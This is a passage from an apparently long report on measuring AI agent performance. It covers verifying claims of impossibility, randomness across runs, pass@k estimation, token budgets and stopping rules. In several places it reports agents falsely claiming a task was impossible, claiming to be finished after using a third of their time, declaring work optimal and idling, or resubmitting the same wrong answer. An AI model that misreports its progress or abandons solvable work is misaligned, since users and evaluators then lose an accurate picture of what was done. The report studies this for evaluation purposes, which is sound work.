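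Running the reference solution, a worked answer prepared by the task's designer, can often settle whether a task is possible. The evaluator should run it with the same tools, permissions and network access that the agent had, and check whether the verifier accepts the result. If it does, the agent's claim that the task was impossible was false. If it doesn't, the task may be broken, but the reference solution may also be out of date, and another solution may still work.

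Without a reference solution, an evaluator can also show that a task is solvable if another model or a person solves it under the same restrictions as the agent. The evaluator should read how they solved it, because remembered answers, like those Cheng and colleagues suspected, would satisfy a verifier without showing that the available tools were enough.

The evaluator should also save the state of the machine when the agent claims the task is impossible, then try the solution both there and in a fresh copy of the environment. During a long run, an agent may delete a file it needs or fill the disk, or an outside service may fail for an hour. If the solution works only in the fresh copy, the task was solvable but something that happened during the run blocked it. The agent's report may then have been accurate about the state of the machine, and the evaluator should check whether the agent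 caused the problem.

Evaluators should audit the verifier too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the verifier had rejected a good result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. Evaluators can test for such faults by checking that the verifier accepts two different correct solutions and rejects an empty one. They should also check that the instructions state everything the verifier requires, because a hidden requirement may make a task impossible in practice even when the software works.

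It is easier to refute a claim of impossibility with these checks than to confirm one. One legitimate solution refutes the claim, whereas a task may still be solvable after ten failed attempts by strong models. Confirming the claim requires either a proof, as in the planning puzzles, or evidence that something every solution needs is missing, such as the six records that never existed. If evaluators can neither find a solution nor confirm that the task is impossible, they should label it "unresolved" and report the number of such tasks alongside the counts of true and false claims.

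## Repeating the attempt to see how much was chance

A run can fail even though the task was solvable, the tools worked and the model made a real attempt. The same model might succeed if the evaluator ran it again with the same instructions. Repeating the run is the most direct way to find out how much of the failure was chance, but it often takes more runs than people expect.

### Why identical runs end differently

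A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, but runs can still differ because computers round numbers as they add them. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

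*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three coding models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination was run ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature the model's developer recommends, for a total of 60,000 runs. With DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, two runs of the same task typically diverged at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Temperature 0 also lowered this model's success rate in that scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. Setting the temperature to 0 may therefore fail to remove chance from an evaluation and also weaken the agent.

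Most differences in wording are harmless, but some lead to different actions. In one task, the agent had to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. Then the agent planned to search for the class in the first run and to check the source code in the second. In the first run, it assumed that it knew the right file and searched only there. It found the class but inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

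Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small early difference that grew into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, because everything a model writes becomes part of the input for its next step. But two runs can't show that the 94th token decided the result, since the first run could still have found the right place later. A better test would be to restart many runs from several points in the transcript and see where the success rate drops.

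The environment also makes results vary between runs. *ARIA* (2026), which describes an agent that tests car dashboard software, ran six test scenarios five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each scenario, all the runs that reached a verdict agreed. The results varied mainly because some runs hit a retry limit or a step limit and ended in an error. Repeating runs that end this way measures the scaffold's limits more than the model's judgement.

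Compaction probably adds variation too, since a second run on the invoice program might have kept the remark about the "vendor" folder. Both scaffolds in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues kept the full history, so the study's figures don't include this effect.

On a single task, the combined effect can be large. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which gives agents office work in real business software and awards partial credit, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Someone who saw only one run of each could have ranked either model higher.

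Benchmark totals vary less, because good and bad luck partly cancel over hundreds of tasks. For each combination that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of the ten totals were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. With typical variation, an evaluator comparing two prompts or two scaffolds still needs about nine full benchmark runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two points, and 36 for one point.

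### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a task with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, all *k* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Pass@*k*, the probability that at least one run succeeds, is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 10% chance per run, pass@10 is about 65%.

| Chance of success per run | At least one success in 5 runs | At least one success in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a success |
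|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 149 |

The evaluator doesn't know *p*, however, and has only *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded. The standard method asks what would have happened if the evaluator had made only *k* of these *n* runs. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. A pick contains no success only if all *k* runs come from the *n* − *c* failures, and there are C(*n* − *c*, *k*) such picks. The share of picks with at least one success is therefore

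pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose one of ten runs succeeded and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 126 of them leave out the successful run, so the estimate is 50%. If fewer than *k* runs failed, every pick of *k* runs includes a success and the estimate is 100%. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator computes the estimate for each task and averages the results.

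Putting the observed success rate into the first formula gives estimates that are too low on average. In this example, it gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% and the evaluator makes two runs to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. The formula gives 0% if neither run succeeds, 75% if one does and 100% if both do. These outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so the average estimate is 62.5%. The counting method gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages to the correct 75%.

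The counting method is right on average because every pick of *k* runs is a fair sample of *k* runs. Because it only picks from existing runs, it can't estimate pass@100 from ten runs, and it gives 0% for every *k* when no run has succeeded.

### How much a series of failures rules out

A model with an estimated success rate of 0% may still be able to solve the task. The evaluator can calculate how high the true rate could be before *n* failures in a row became very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a probability below 5%, the highest such rate *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

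After one failed run, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate at the task is 95%, so a single failure rules out almost nothing. After five failures in five runs, the bound is 45%, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time would fail all five runs about one time in twenty. The bound falls to 26% after ten straight failures and 9.5% after thirty, and it takes 299 to bring it below 1%.

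A single success, if genuine, proves that the model can do the task, but it shows little about how reliably it does so. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%.

These bounds apply only to the set-up used for the runs. If the developer had written the wrong folder name in the instructions for the invoice program, the agent might fail ten times out of ten, and the 26% bound would apply only to a model given the wrong folder name. Repeating the attempt reveals bad luck in token sampling or a temporary fault, but not a cause that affects every run.

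### Why an average can mislead

Evaluators often know a model's average success rate but not its rate on each task. Two models could both average 46%, one with a 46% chance on every task and the other with a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 2% chance on the other half. After ten runs per task, the first model would have solved almost 100% of the tasks at least once. The second would have solved nearly all of its easy tasks but only 18% of its hard ones, so its pass@10, the share of tasks solved at least once in ten runs, would be 59%.

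One failure also means something different for each model. If the first model fails a task, its chance of success on the next run is still 46%. If the second fails, the task is probably hard, because that model fails 98% of runs on hard tasks and only 10% on the others. After the failure, the probability that the task is hard rises from 50% to about 91%, and the chance of success on the next run falls to about 10%. The bound of 95% after one failure is still correct when nothing else is known, but results on similar tasks can make a single failure much more informative.

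Real agents are somewhere between these two cases. DeepSWE-preview, run in the scaffold used to train it, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. If every task had the same chance of being solved, the model would solve 88% of them at least once in five runs and only 0.5% all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. The tasks therefore differ a lot in how likely the model is to solve them, and it never solved almost half of them in five runs. But in an average single run, the model also failed more than a third of the tasks that it solved at least once in five.

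The share of failures due to chance seems to shrink as models improve. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests agents that trace faults in software systems to their cause, giving two OpenAI models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three passes at every case. The share of cases solved at least once was only two to seven percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved in some passes and missed in others fell from 32–36% for Luna to 7–8% for Sol.

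With Luna, the Codex agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in its three passes, so it failed on an average of 31%. Each case with mixed results had at least one failure in three passes, and together these cases account for at least 11 of the 31 percentage points. At least a third of the agent's failures with Luna were therefore on cases it solved in another pass. A single failure with Sol is more likely to repeat than one with Luna, at least on this kind of work.

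Other failures persist across repeated attempts. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code three times on planning and optimisation problems. On the hard tasks, the share of runs that produced a workable plan stayed low each time, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. Chance probably doesn't explain most of those failures, though the share could stay steady even if the agent solved somewhat different tasks each time.

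Counting successes across many runs usually adds a few problems to the total from a single run. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems run as a test by the research group Epoch AI. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a run in which GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, including four that no model had solved before. Other models had solved 13 in earlier runs, including two that GPT-5.2 Pro missed, so Epoch AI's count of problems solved by any model rose to 17. The two misses could be bad luck or real gaps in that model, and only further runs by GPT-5.2 Pro could have shown which.

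Published data are much less informative about tasks that a model solves once in fifty or a hundred runs. Bjarnason and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute both made ten runs per combination, and several of the other studies made three. A task with a 2% success rate has an 82% chance of going unsolved in ten runs, in which case its results look the same as those of a task the model can never solve.

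### Variation on longer tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, so we might expect their results to vary more from run to run. To measure this in *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to more than two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which gave 23,392 completed runs, or "episodes".

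In the standard scaffold, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% in the three longer groups. The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. On a measure that gives partial credit, the programming score fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while the document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some documents that take a person an hour to process take an agent only a few tool calls, so human time is only a rough guide to how long a task is for an agent.

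Khanal and colleagues divided the variance of results on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter ones. This "variance amplification factor" was between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four strongest models and between 0.26 and 1.26 for the other six, so the weakest models' results became more uniform as tasks got longer. The researchers conclude that high amplification is a sign of capability, because a capable model sometimes succeeds on long tasks, while a weak one almost always fails.

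Most of this pattern follows from the success rates alone. A pass-or-fail result with success rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50% and smallest near 0% or 100%. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93.3% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones, so its variance rose from 0.063 to 0.140, a factor of 2.2, close to the reported 2.49. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, which gives a factor of 0.31, compared with the reported 0.26. The factor adds little information beyond the success rates, although Khanal and colleagues advise choosing models that score high on both.

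The paper also defines the factor as variance across tasks, not between runs of one task. Suppose a model always solves the same 83% of the long tasks and never solves the rest. Nothing would depend on chance, yet the factor would be just as high. To measure chance directly, one could count how often the three runs of a task have different outcomes, separately for short and long tasks.

The paper also reports that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the model completed even the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues take this as evidence that agents persist in early mistakes. But their scaffold also ended a run if the model kept replying without calling a tool after three reminders, so models giving up could have produced the same numbers. The transcripts could show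 which happened.

Their trial run revealed a source of error that more runs would not have averaged out. Three models on free accounts reached their daily request limit after the short tasks and before the long ones. This inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%, because most of the missing runs were on the harder tasks. The researchers used paid services for the full study.

### OpenAI's 4,000 mathematics problems

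When a company publishes only its successes, nobody else can calculate a success rate. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten mathematical problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. The solutions prove that the model could solve these ten problems, but they don't show whether OpenAI tried twelve problems or a thousand.

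In October, OpenAI released 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It said it had posed about 4,000 problems to the unreleased model behind the papers, so about 9.3% of them led to a solution or progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and reports special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems posed.

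Given this denominator, a mathematician who gives the model problems of similar difficulty should expect it to fail on most of them, which the list of successes alone would not suggest. The rate depends on how OpenAI chose the problems, so it isn't a general measure of mathematical ability. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, but we can't tell what the difference means without knowing how the two sets of problems compare.

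About 3,600 problems on the list have no published result, so Marcus (2026) goes too far in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, which objected the day after the release that the public knew nothing about the failure rate. But Marcus has a point about the procedure. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the company said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That describes only the successes. It doesn't establish how many times the model tried each of the other problems or how those runs ended, and some of them could have stopped early.

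If the model had one run at each problem, 9.3% is an estimate of its average pass@1, and it probably undercounts what the model could solve with more runs. The size of the undercount depends on how the model's chances vary between problems. At one extreme, the model would solve the same 372 problems every time and no others, so more runs would add nothing. At the other, it would have a 9.3% chance on every problem, and ten runs at each would solve about 62% of the list, or about 2,500 problems. Equal chances give the highest total for a given average, because otherwise some runs go to problems the model would have solved anyway. One run per problem can't distinguish these extremes.

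OpenAI could narrow the range by running the same model again on only the problems it solved, without showing it the solutions. This would take about a tenth as much compute as repeating the full list. If the model solves nearly all of those problems again, the set it can solve is fairly fixed, and most of its failures would repeat. If it solves only about one in ten, its successes were largely luck, and it would solve hundreds of new problems in a second run at the full list.

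One of the most important results suggests that the model can do more than the standard procedure shows. It is a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, and Leech and colleagues infer that the zeta proof took far more. If so, the three-hour procedure might have recorded this problem as a failure. This doesn't show whether extra computing helps more in repeated short runs or in one longer run.

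Benchmark designers usually have a reference solution, so they know that a failure was avoidable. Nobody has a solution to the unsolved problems on the list, and some may have no answer that current mathematics can prove. The undercount will therefore remain uncertain until someone solves more of them.

### Whether pass@k means anything without a verifier

One objection to pass@*k* is that a user wants one correct answer, and ten attempts help only if something can identify the correct one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts will include a correct answer 65% of the time, but a user who picks one at random will still be right only 10% of the time. Kaddour and colleagues found that models are poor judges of finished work, so letting a model pick would raise the user's chance only slightly above 10%.

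For such a user the objection is correct. The figure that matters is pass@1, or the chance that all *k* runs succeed if the agent will do the same job many times. For DeepSWE-preview, the chance that all five runs succeed was only 15.5%, even though its pass@5 was 52.9%.

An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do has a verifier even if the user does not, so one confirmed success shows that the model can do the task. In some kinds of work, the user has a reliable check too. An intruder can see whether an attempt to break into a computer worked, so pass@*k* can describe the real threat from a dangerous capability better than pass@1.

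Mathematical proofs can be checked automatically if they are written in a proof-checking language such as Lean. Of OpenAI's October results, 42% came with a complete proof of this kind, and someone has to judge the rest another way. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by October 10. Strict checking can also miss correct arguments. Epoch AI gives models open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and accepts only formal proofs, and it warns that translating a major result into a formal proof is almost a project of its own. A model that finds the right argument but can't formalise it fails this test, however many runs it gets.

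Pass@*k* is also misleading if wrong answers can pass. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%. A verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in 100 failed runs. If the model's true success rate is also 1%, about half of the answers this verifier accepts are wrong. An evaluator who gets one success after dozens of failures should read that run's transcript and check the solution before concluding that the model can do the task.

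## Giving one attempt a larger budget

Repeated runs under the same limit can't show which tasks a model would solve with more time per run. A larger budget can, but it affects only the runs that the scaffold cut off. If the model ended the run itself, the extra tokens go unused unless the evaluator restarts the agent or prompts it to continue.

### Telling a stop from a cut-off

An evaluator can usually tell from the log whether the agent stopped on its own or was cut off, because the token count is below the limit in the first case and at the limit in the second. If the scaffold uses continue prompts, the evaluator should instead check the count at the agent's last serious action.

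On some long tasks, agents stop by themselves much more often than they are cut off. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, analysed 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks with time limits of two to twelve hours. An agent can submit work as often as it likes, and its best score counts. In 66% of the runs, the agent ended the run itself, after a median of 32% of the allotted time. In its last message, the agent claimed to have finished in 87% of these runs and mentioned the time in only 3%.

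To estimate how many points the agents lost by stopping early, Zheng and colleagues found other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score when the agent stopped but kept working. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. Nobody made the stopped agents continue, so they may have had less left to try than the agents that kept working. But matching the runs more closely gave similar or larger gains, which makes that explanation less likely.

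A model's score at a fixed budget depends partly on how long it works before stopping. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each used a median of 21% of the allotted time. They gained the least per hour allotted but the most per hour worked.

Early stops can also become more common as tasks get longer. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,050 business tasks that a scripted solution had already completed. Among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, 2.4% of those on the shortest tasks ended with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of the tool calls unused. On the longest tasks, 54.0% ended this way, and a larger budget of tool calls alone would probably have changed little in those runs.

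The most direct test of a limit is to let the runs it cut off continue. *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark of agents that control devices, did this with 83 runs, raising the limit from 20 turns to 50. The share of goals met rose by 0.13 percentage points for each GPT model, 3.1 for DeepSeek and 14.7 for Gemini, so the 20-turn limit had hidden a good deal of Gemini's ability but almost none of the GPT models'.

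### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

The broadest of these budget studies is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It reports results for up to twelve models on seven benchmarks. The researchers measured inference compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task, in tokens.

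The main experiment tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Three give the agent tools: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. The other two are sets of questions answered without tools. Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many fields, and HealthBench scores medical answers against criteria written by doctors. The researchers added earlier AISI data from 71 hacking exercises and from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

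Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks, 50 million on the hacking exercises and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. Compaction began when the context passed 130,000 tokens. In the main experiment, every model ran five times on each task under each of two conditions. In the first, the scaffold returned "Your answer has been saved" after every submission. In the second, it reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the run at the first fully correct answer.

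A model could submit up to 999 times, and declaring itself finished did not end the run. After each submission that did not end the run, the scaffold prompted it to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. If the model submitted at least three times in a row without using any other tool, a second model compared the answers, and the scaffold ended the run if they were equivalent. On FrontierMath, this check also applied when the model had done calculations between submissions.

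### What the success curve shows

McFadyen and colleagues present the results as success curves, which show the share of runs that had produced a correct answer by each number of tokens. Suppose ten runs have a limit of 10 million tokens, and four succeed, after 0.2, 0.6, 3 and 7 million. The curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens, 30% at 5 million and 40% at 10 million. One set of long runs gives the score at every smaller budget, provided the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit.

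The researchers compared the score at their own limit with the score at the largest budget that other evaluators usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
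| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, which the paper doesn't give, shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget (each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the budget ratio). The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the usual budget was already close to the new one. Per tenfold increase, success rose almost as fast as on FrontierMath. Gains also varied widely between models. For FrontierMath, the stated spread is 11.0 points, nearly as large as the average gain, and the benchmark had only twelve problems.

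On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools, so they used the extra tokens mostly to give further answers. The gain was 15.5 points when the scaffold flagged wrong answers and 8.3 points when it didn't.

To test whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

*g* is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A value below 1 counts as a plateau, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. In the invented example, the last doubling raised success from 30% to 40%, so *g* is about 33 and the curve is still rising steeply.

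The threshold is so low that one or two runs can decide the result. With 100 tasks and five runs per task, one success in the second half of the budget leaves *g* at 0.7, and two raise it to 1.3. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model and condition, a single late success rules out a plateau. There may therefore be very little left to find even when a result is classed as "still rising".

The result is more convincing where the models agree. All six were still improving at the limit on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the hacking exercises. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving. Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it was too weak to get further, and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it had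 already completed most of the attack.

A score curve can also flatten because agents stop. On AutoLab, the average score rose about nine times more slowly late in the budget than early. Over the same period, the share of agents still working fell from 81% to 44%. Zheng and colleagues attribute 28% of the flattening, measured on a logarithmic scale, to agents that had stopped, and the rest to slower progress by those still working. An evaluator who sees a plateau should check how many runs were still active before treating the plateau as the model's limit.

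### First answers that come too soon

Most benchmarks accept one answer per run. In the AISI experiment, the share of runs with a correct answer rose by 6 to 17 percentage points after the first submission, averaged over the two conditions.

| Benchmark | Gain after the first answer, without feedback | With feedback | Failed runs with feedback that ended in a repeated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 86% |
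| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 61% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | over 99% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 99% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 92% |

The gains without feedback are the most informative about early stopping. These models were only invited to think again, without being told whether their previous answer was right, and in 5 to 13% of runs they went on to replace a wrong answer with a correct one. An ordinary evaluation would have recorded each of these runs as a failure, although the model could do better and had plenty of budget left.

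Scoring the best submission overstates the model's performance, however. If a model answers correctly on its second try but switches to a wrong answer on its third, it gets full credit, even though a user who takes the final answer gets the wrong one. Each new answer is also another chance to guess right. When the researchers instead scored the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks, and it fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

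On SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a correct repair kept it, so their last submission was about as good as their best. The 12.7-point gain there is the study's clearest evidence that models submit work too early. The 25.2-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is the weakest evidence, because reaching 90% of it took 13 submissions and the models could use the fact that each earlier guess had failed. Repeated guessing with that information can raise a score by itself.

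The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts of how runs ended, covers the runs that never succeeded. In these runs, the scaffold had told the model that its answer was wrong and suggested a different approach. Most still ended with the model submitting the same answer again, and few ran out of tokens. This is a kind of giving up, even if it is never stated, and a larger budget would not have helped. Some of these models might have tried a different approach next if the scaffold hadn't ended the run.

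### Longer tasks need more tokens

Some tasks take more work than the usual budget allows. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's hacking exercises. Tokens rose roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

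A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The attack in The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In an earlier experiment, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that about 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

A larger token budget changes estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a given probability. AISI uses a probability of 80%. For the best models, the estimated horizon on hacking exercises was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress look faster, because newer models gained more from it. Over the past year, the trend in horizons was about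 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

The token budget is probably not the only limit on long tasks. If it were, an exponent of 1.0 or less would mean that twenty times the tokens extend the horizon at least twentyfold, but the horizon grew only about sevenfold. The comparison is rough, because the exponent describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success in four runs out of five. Still, it suggests that many failures on the longest hacking tasks would remain at any practical budget.

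In Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, agents often stopped with most of their allowance unused on the longest business tasks, even though those tasks needed the most tool calls. A failed long task may therefore need either a larger budget or a prompt to continue, depending on how the run ended.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can give them all to one run or divide them among ten. McFadyen and colleagues call these serial and parallel scaling. They compared the two at each benchmark's full budget, counting a task as solved under parallel scaling if any of the ten runs solved it.

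| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Fresh starts helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where an attempt needs few tokens and leaves no work to build on. On the three benchmarks with tools, ten runs did better than one long run only near the top of the tested budget range, because a run with too small a share of the budget can't finish the task. Newer models gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did slightly better with one long run.

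The comparison is less even than it looks, because most of the single long runs ended in a repeated answer long before they had used their budget. The ten short runs could use the tokens that the long run left over, so part of the advantage of parallel runs is that they get around early stopping.

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 hours for each of 134 tasks, such as rewriting a software library or building a machine-checked proof. The scaffold doesn't let agents stop, which removes much of the problem of giving up early. Agents could submit work and get feedback throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve, so it kept improving, but more and more slowly.

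On 17 of the tasks, the researchers compared one 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The long run scored 43.0 and the best short run scored 36.1. Both approaches had 12 hours in total, so the difference must come from work and experience the agent could carry forward. A smaller comparison suggests the saved work matters more than an unbroken conversation. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 43.4 when the scaffold regularly started a new agent on the existing files with a page of progress notes, and 42.6 in one continuing session.

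Other recent studies disagree about whether one long run is better than several short ones. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score on a machine-learning task from 52.0 to 52.7, but taking the best of several 6-hour runs gave a better result on the same budget. *Infrathon* (2026), which tests agents on making AI software run faster, compared the two approaches for two models on six tasks each. Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with it on three and with several short runs on the other three.

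These results make sense if a long run is worth the time only while the agent is still building on its earlier work. Recorded AutoLab runs support this. When Zheng and colleagues replayed them with a rule that starts a fresh run whenever the agent quits, scores rose by 4.4 points within the same time limit. But replacing an agent that was still working with a fresh one after 10% of the budget lowered scores by 5.8 points. Even when an agent had gone 30% of its budget without improving, letting it continue was better than starting again.

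A long stretch without progress is a poor reason to end a run. In one *EdgeBench* task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal. Its best score was about 52 after four hours, rose to nearly 60 in the next hour and ended at 67. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved the score.

Averages over many tasks are much easier to predict. *EdgeBench* fits them with the curve *S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β), where *S*max is the highest score the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β sets how steeply it rises. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours, the curve predicted the average score up to hour 12 with a typical error of less than one point. An evaluator could use such a curve to estimate how much a larger budget would raise a benchmark score without running the full budget, but not to predict whether one failed run was about to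 succeed.

### When more budget does not help, or does harm

A larger budget doesn't help a model that has stopped trying, even if the scaffold keeps the run open. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents that were speeding up a piece of GPU code repeatedly declared their versions optimal and waited, despite restarts and prompts to continue. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the scaffold cut off 21 of 60 runs at 5 million tokens. Some agents improved substantially once the researchers removed the limit, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite frequently declared its task complete early.

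Extra budget is also wasted if the task can't be done. In Chen and colleagues' blocked repair tasks, a higher step limit would only have produced more failed calls.

Success curves can't show when a larger budget makes an answer worse, because a run that has succeeded once counts as a success from then on. They hide cases like the HealthBench models that spoiled good answers. Restarts can also make results worse. In the AutoLab replays, restarting after every stop improved the score only if the scaffold kept the best submission. If it returned the last attempt's result, the score was 7.7 points lower than with a single run. A user who gives an agent more time should therefore save intermediate versions and have some way to tell which is best.

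Finally, a larger budget can cost more than the added successes are worth. The cost per success is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. If 100 runs cost $2 each and five succeed, each success costs $40. A larger budget might raise the cost to $10 per run and the number of successes to 30, which would lower the cost per success to about $33. If an even larger budget costs $25 per run and adds only two more successes, the cost per success rises to about $78. AISI found that the cost per success on its difficult hacking tasks also fell and then rose as the budget grew. Its runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so the expense comes mainly from repeating them over many tasks.

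Ending runs that look hopeless can save some of that money. In *BAGEN* (2026), the scaffold regularly asked the model whether it could still finish and stopped the run if it answered no. This saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. That may be a good trade for a company with a large bill, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should not use this rule, since it records a failure whenever the model wrongly answers that it can't finish.

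## Comparing scaffolds

The rules for what ends a run vary between scaffolds, and a larger budget can't help once a run has ended. The same model may therefore finish a task in one scaffold and abandon it in another.

### What ends a run

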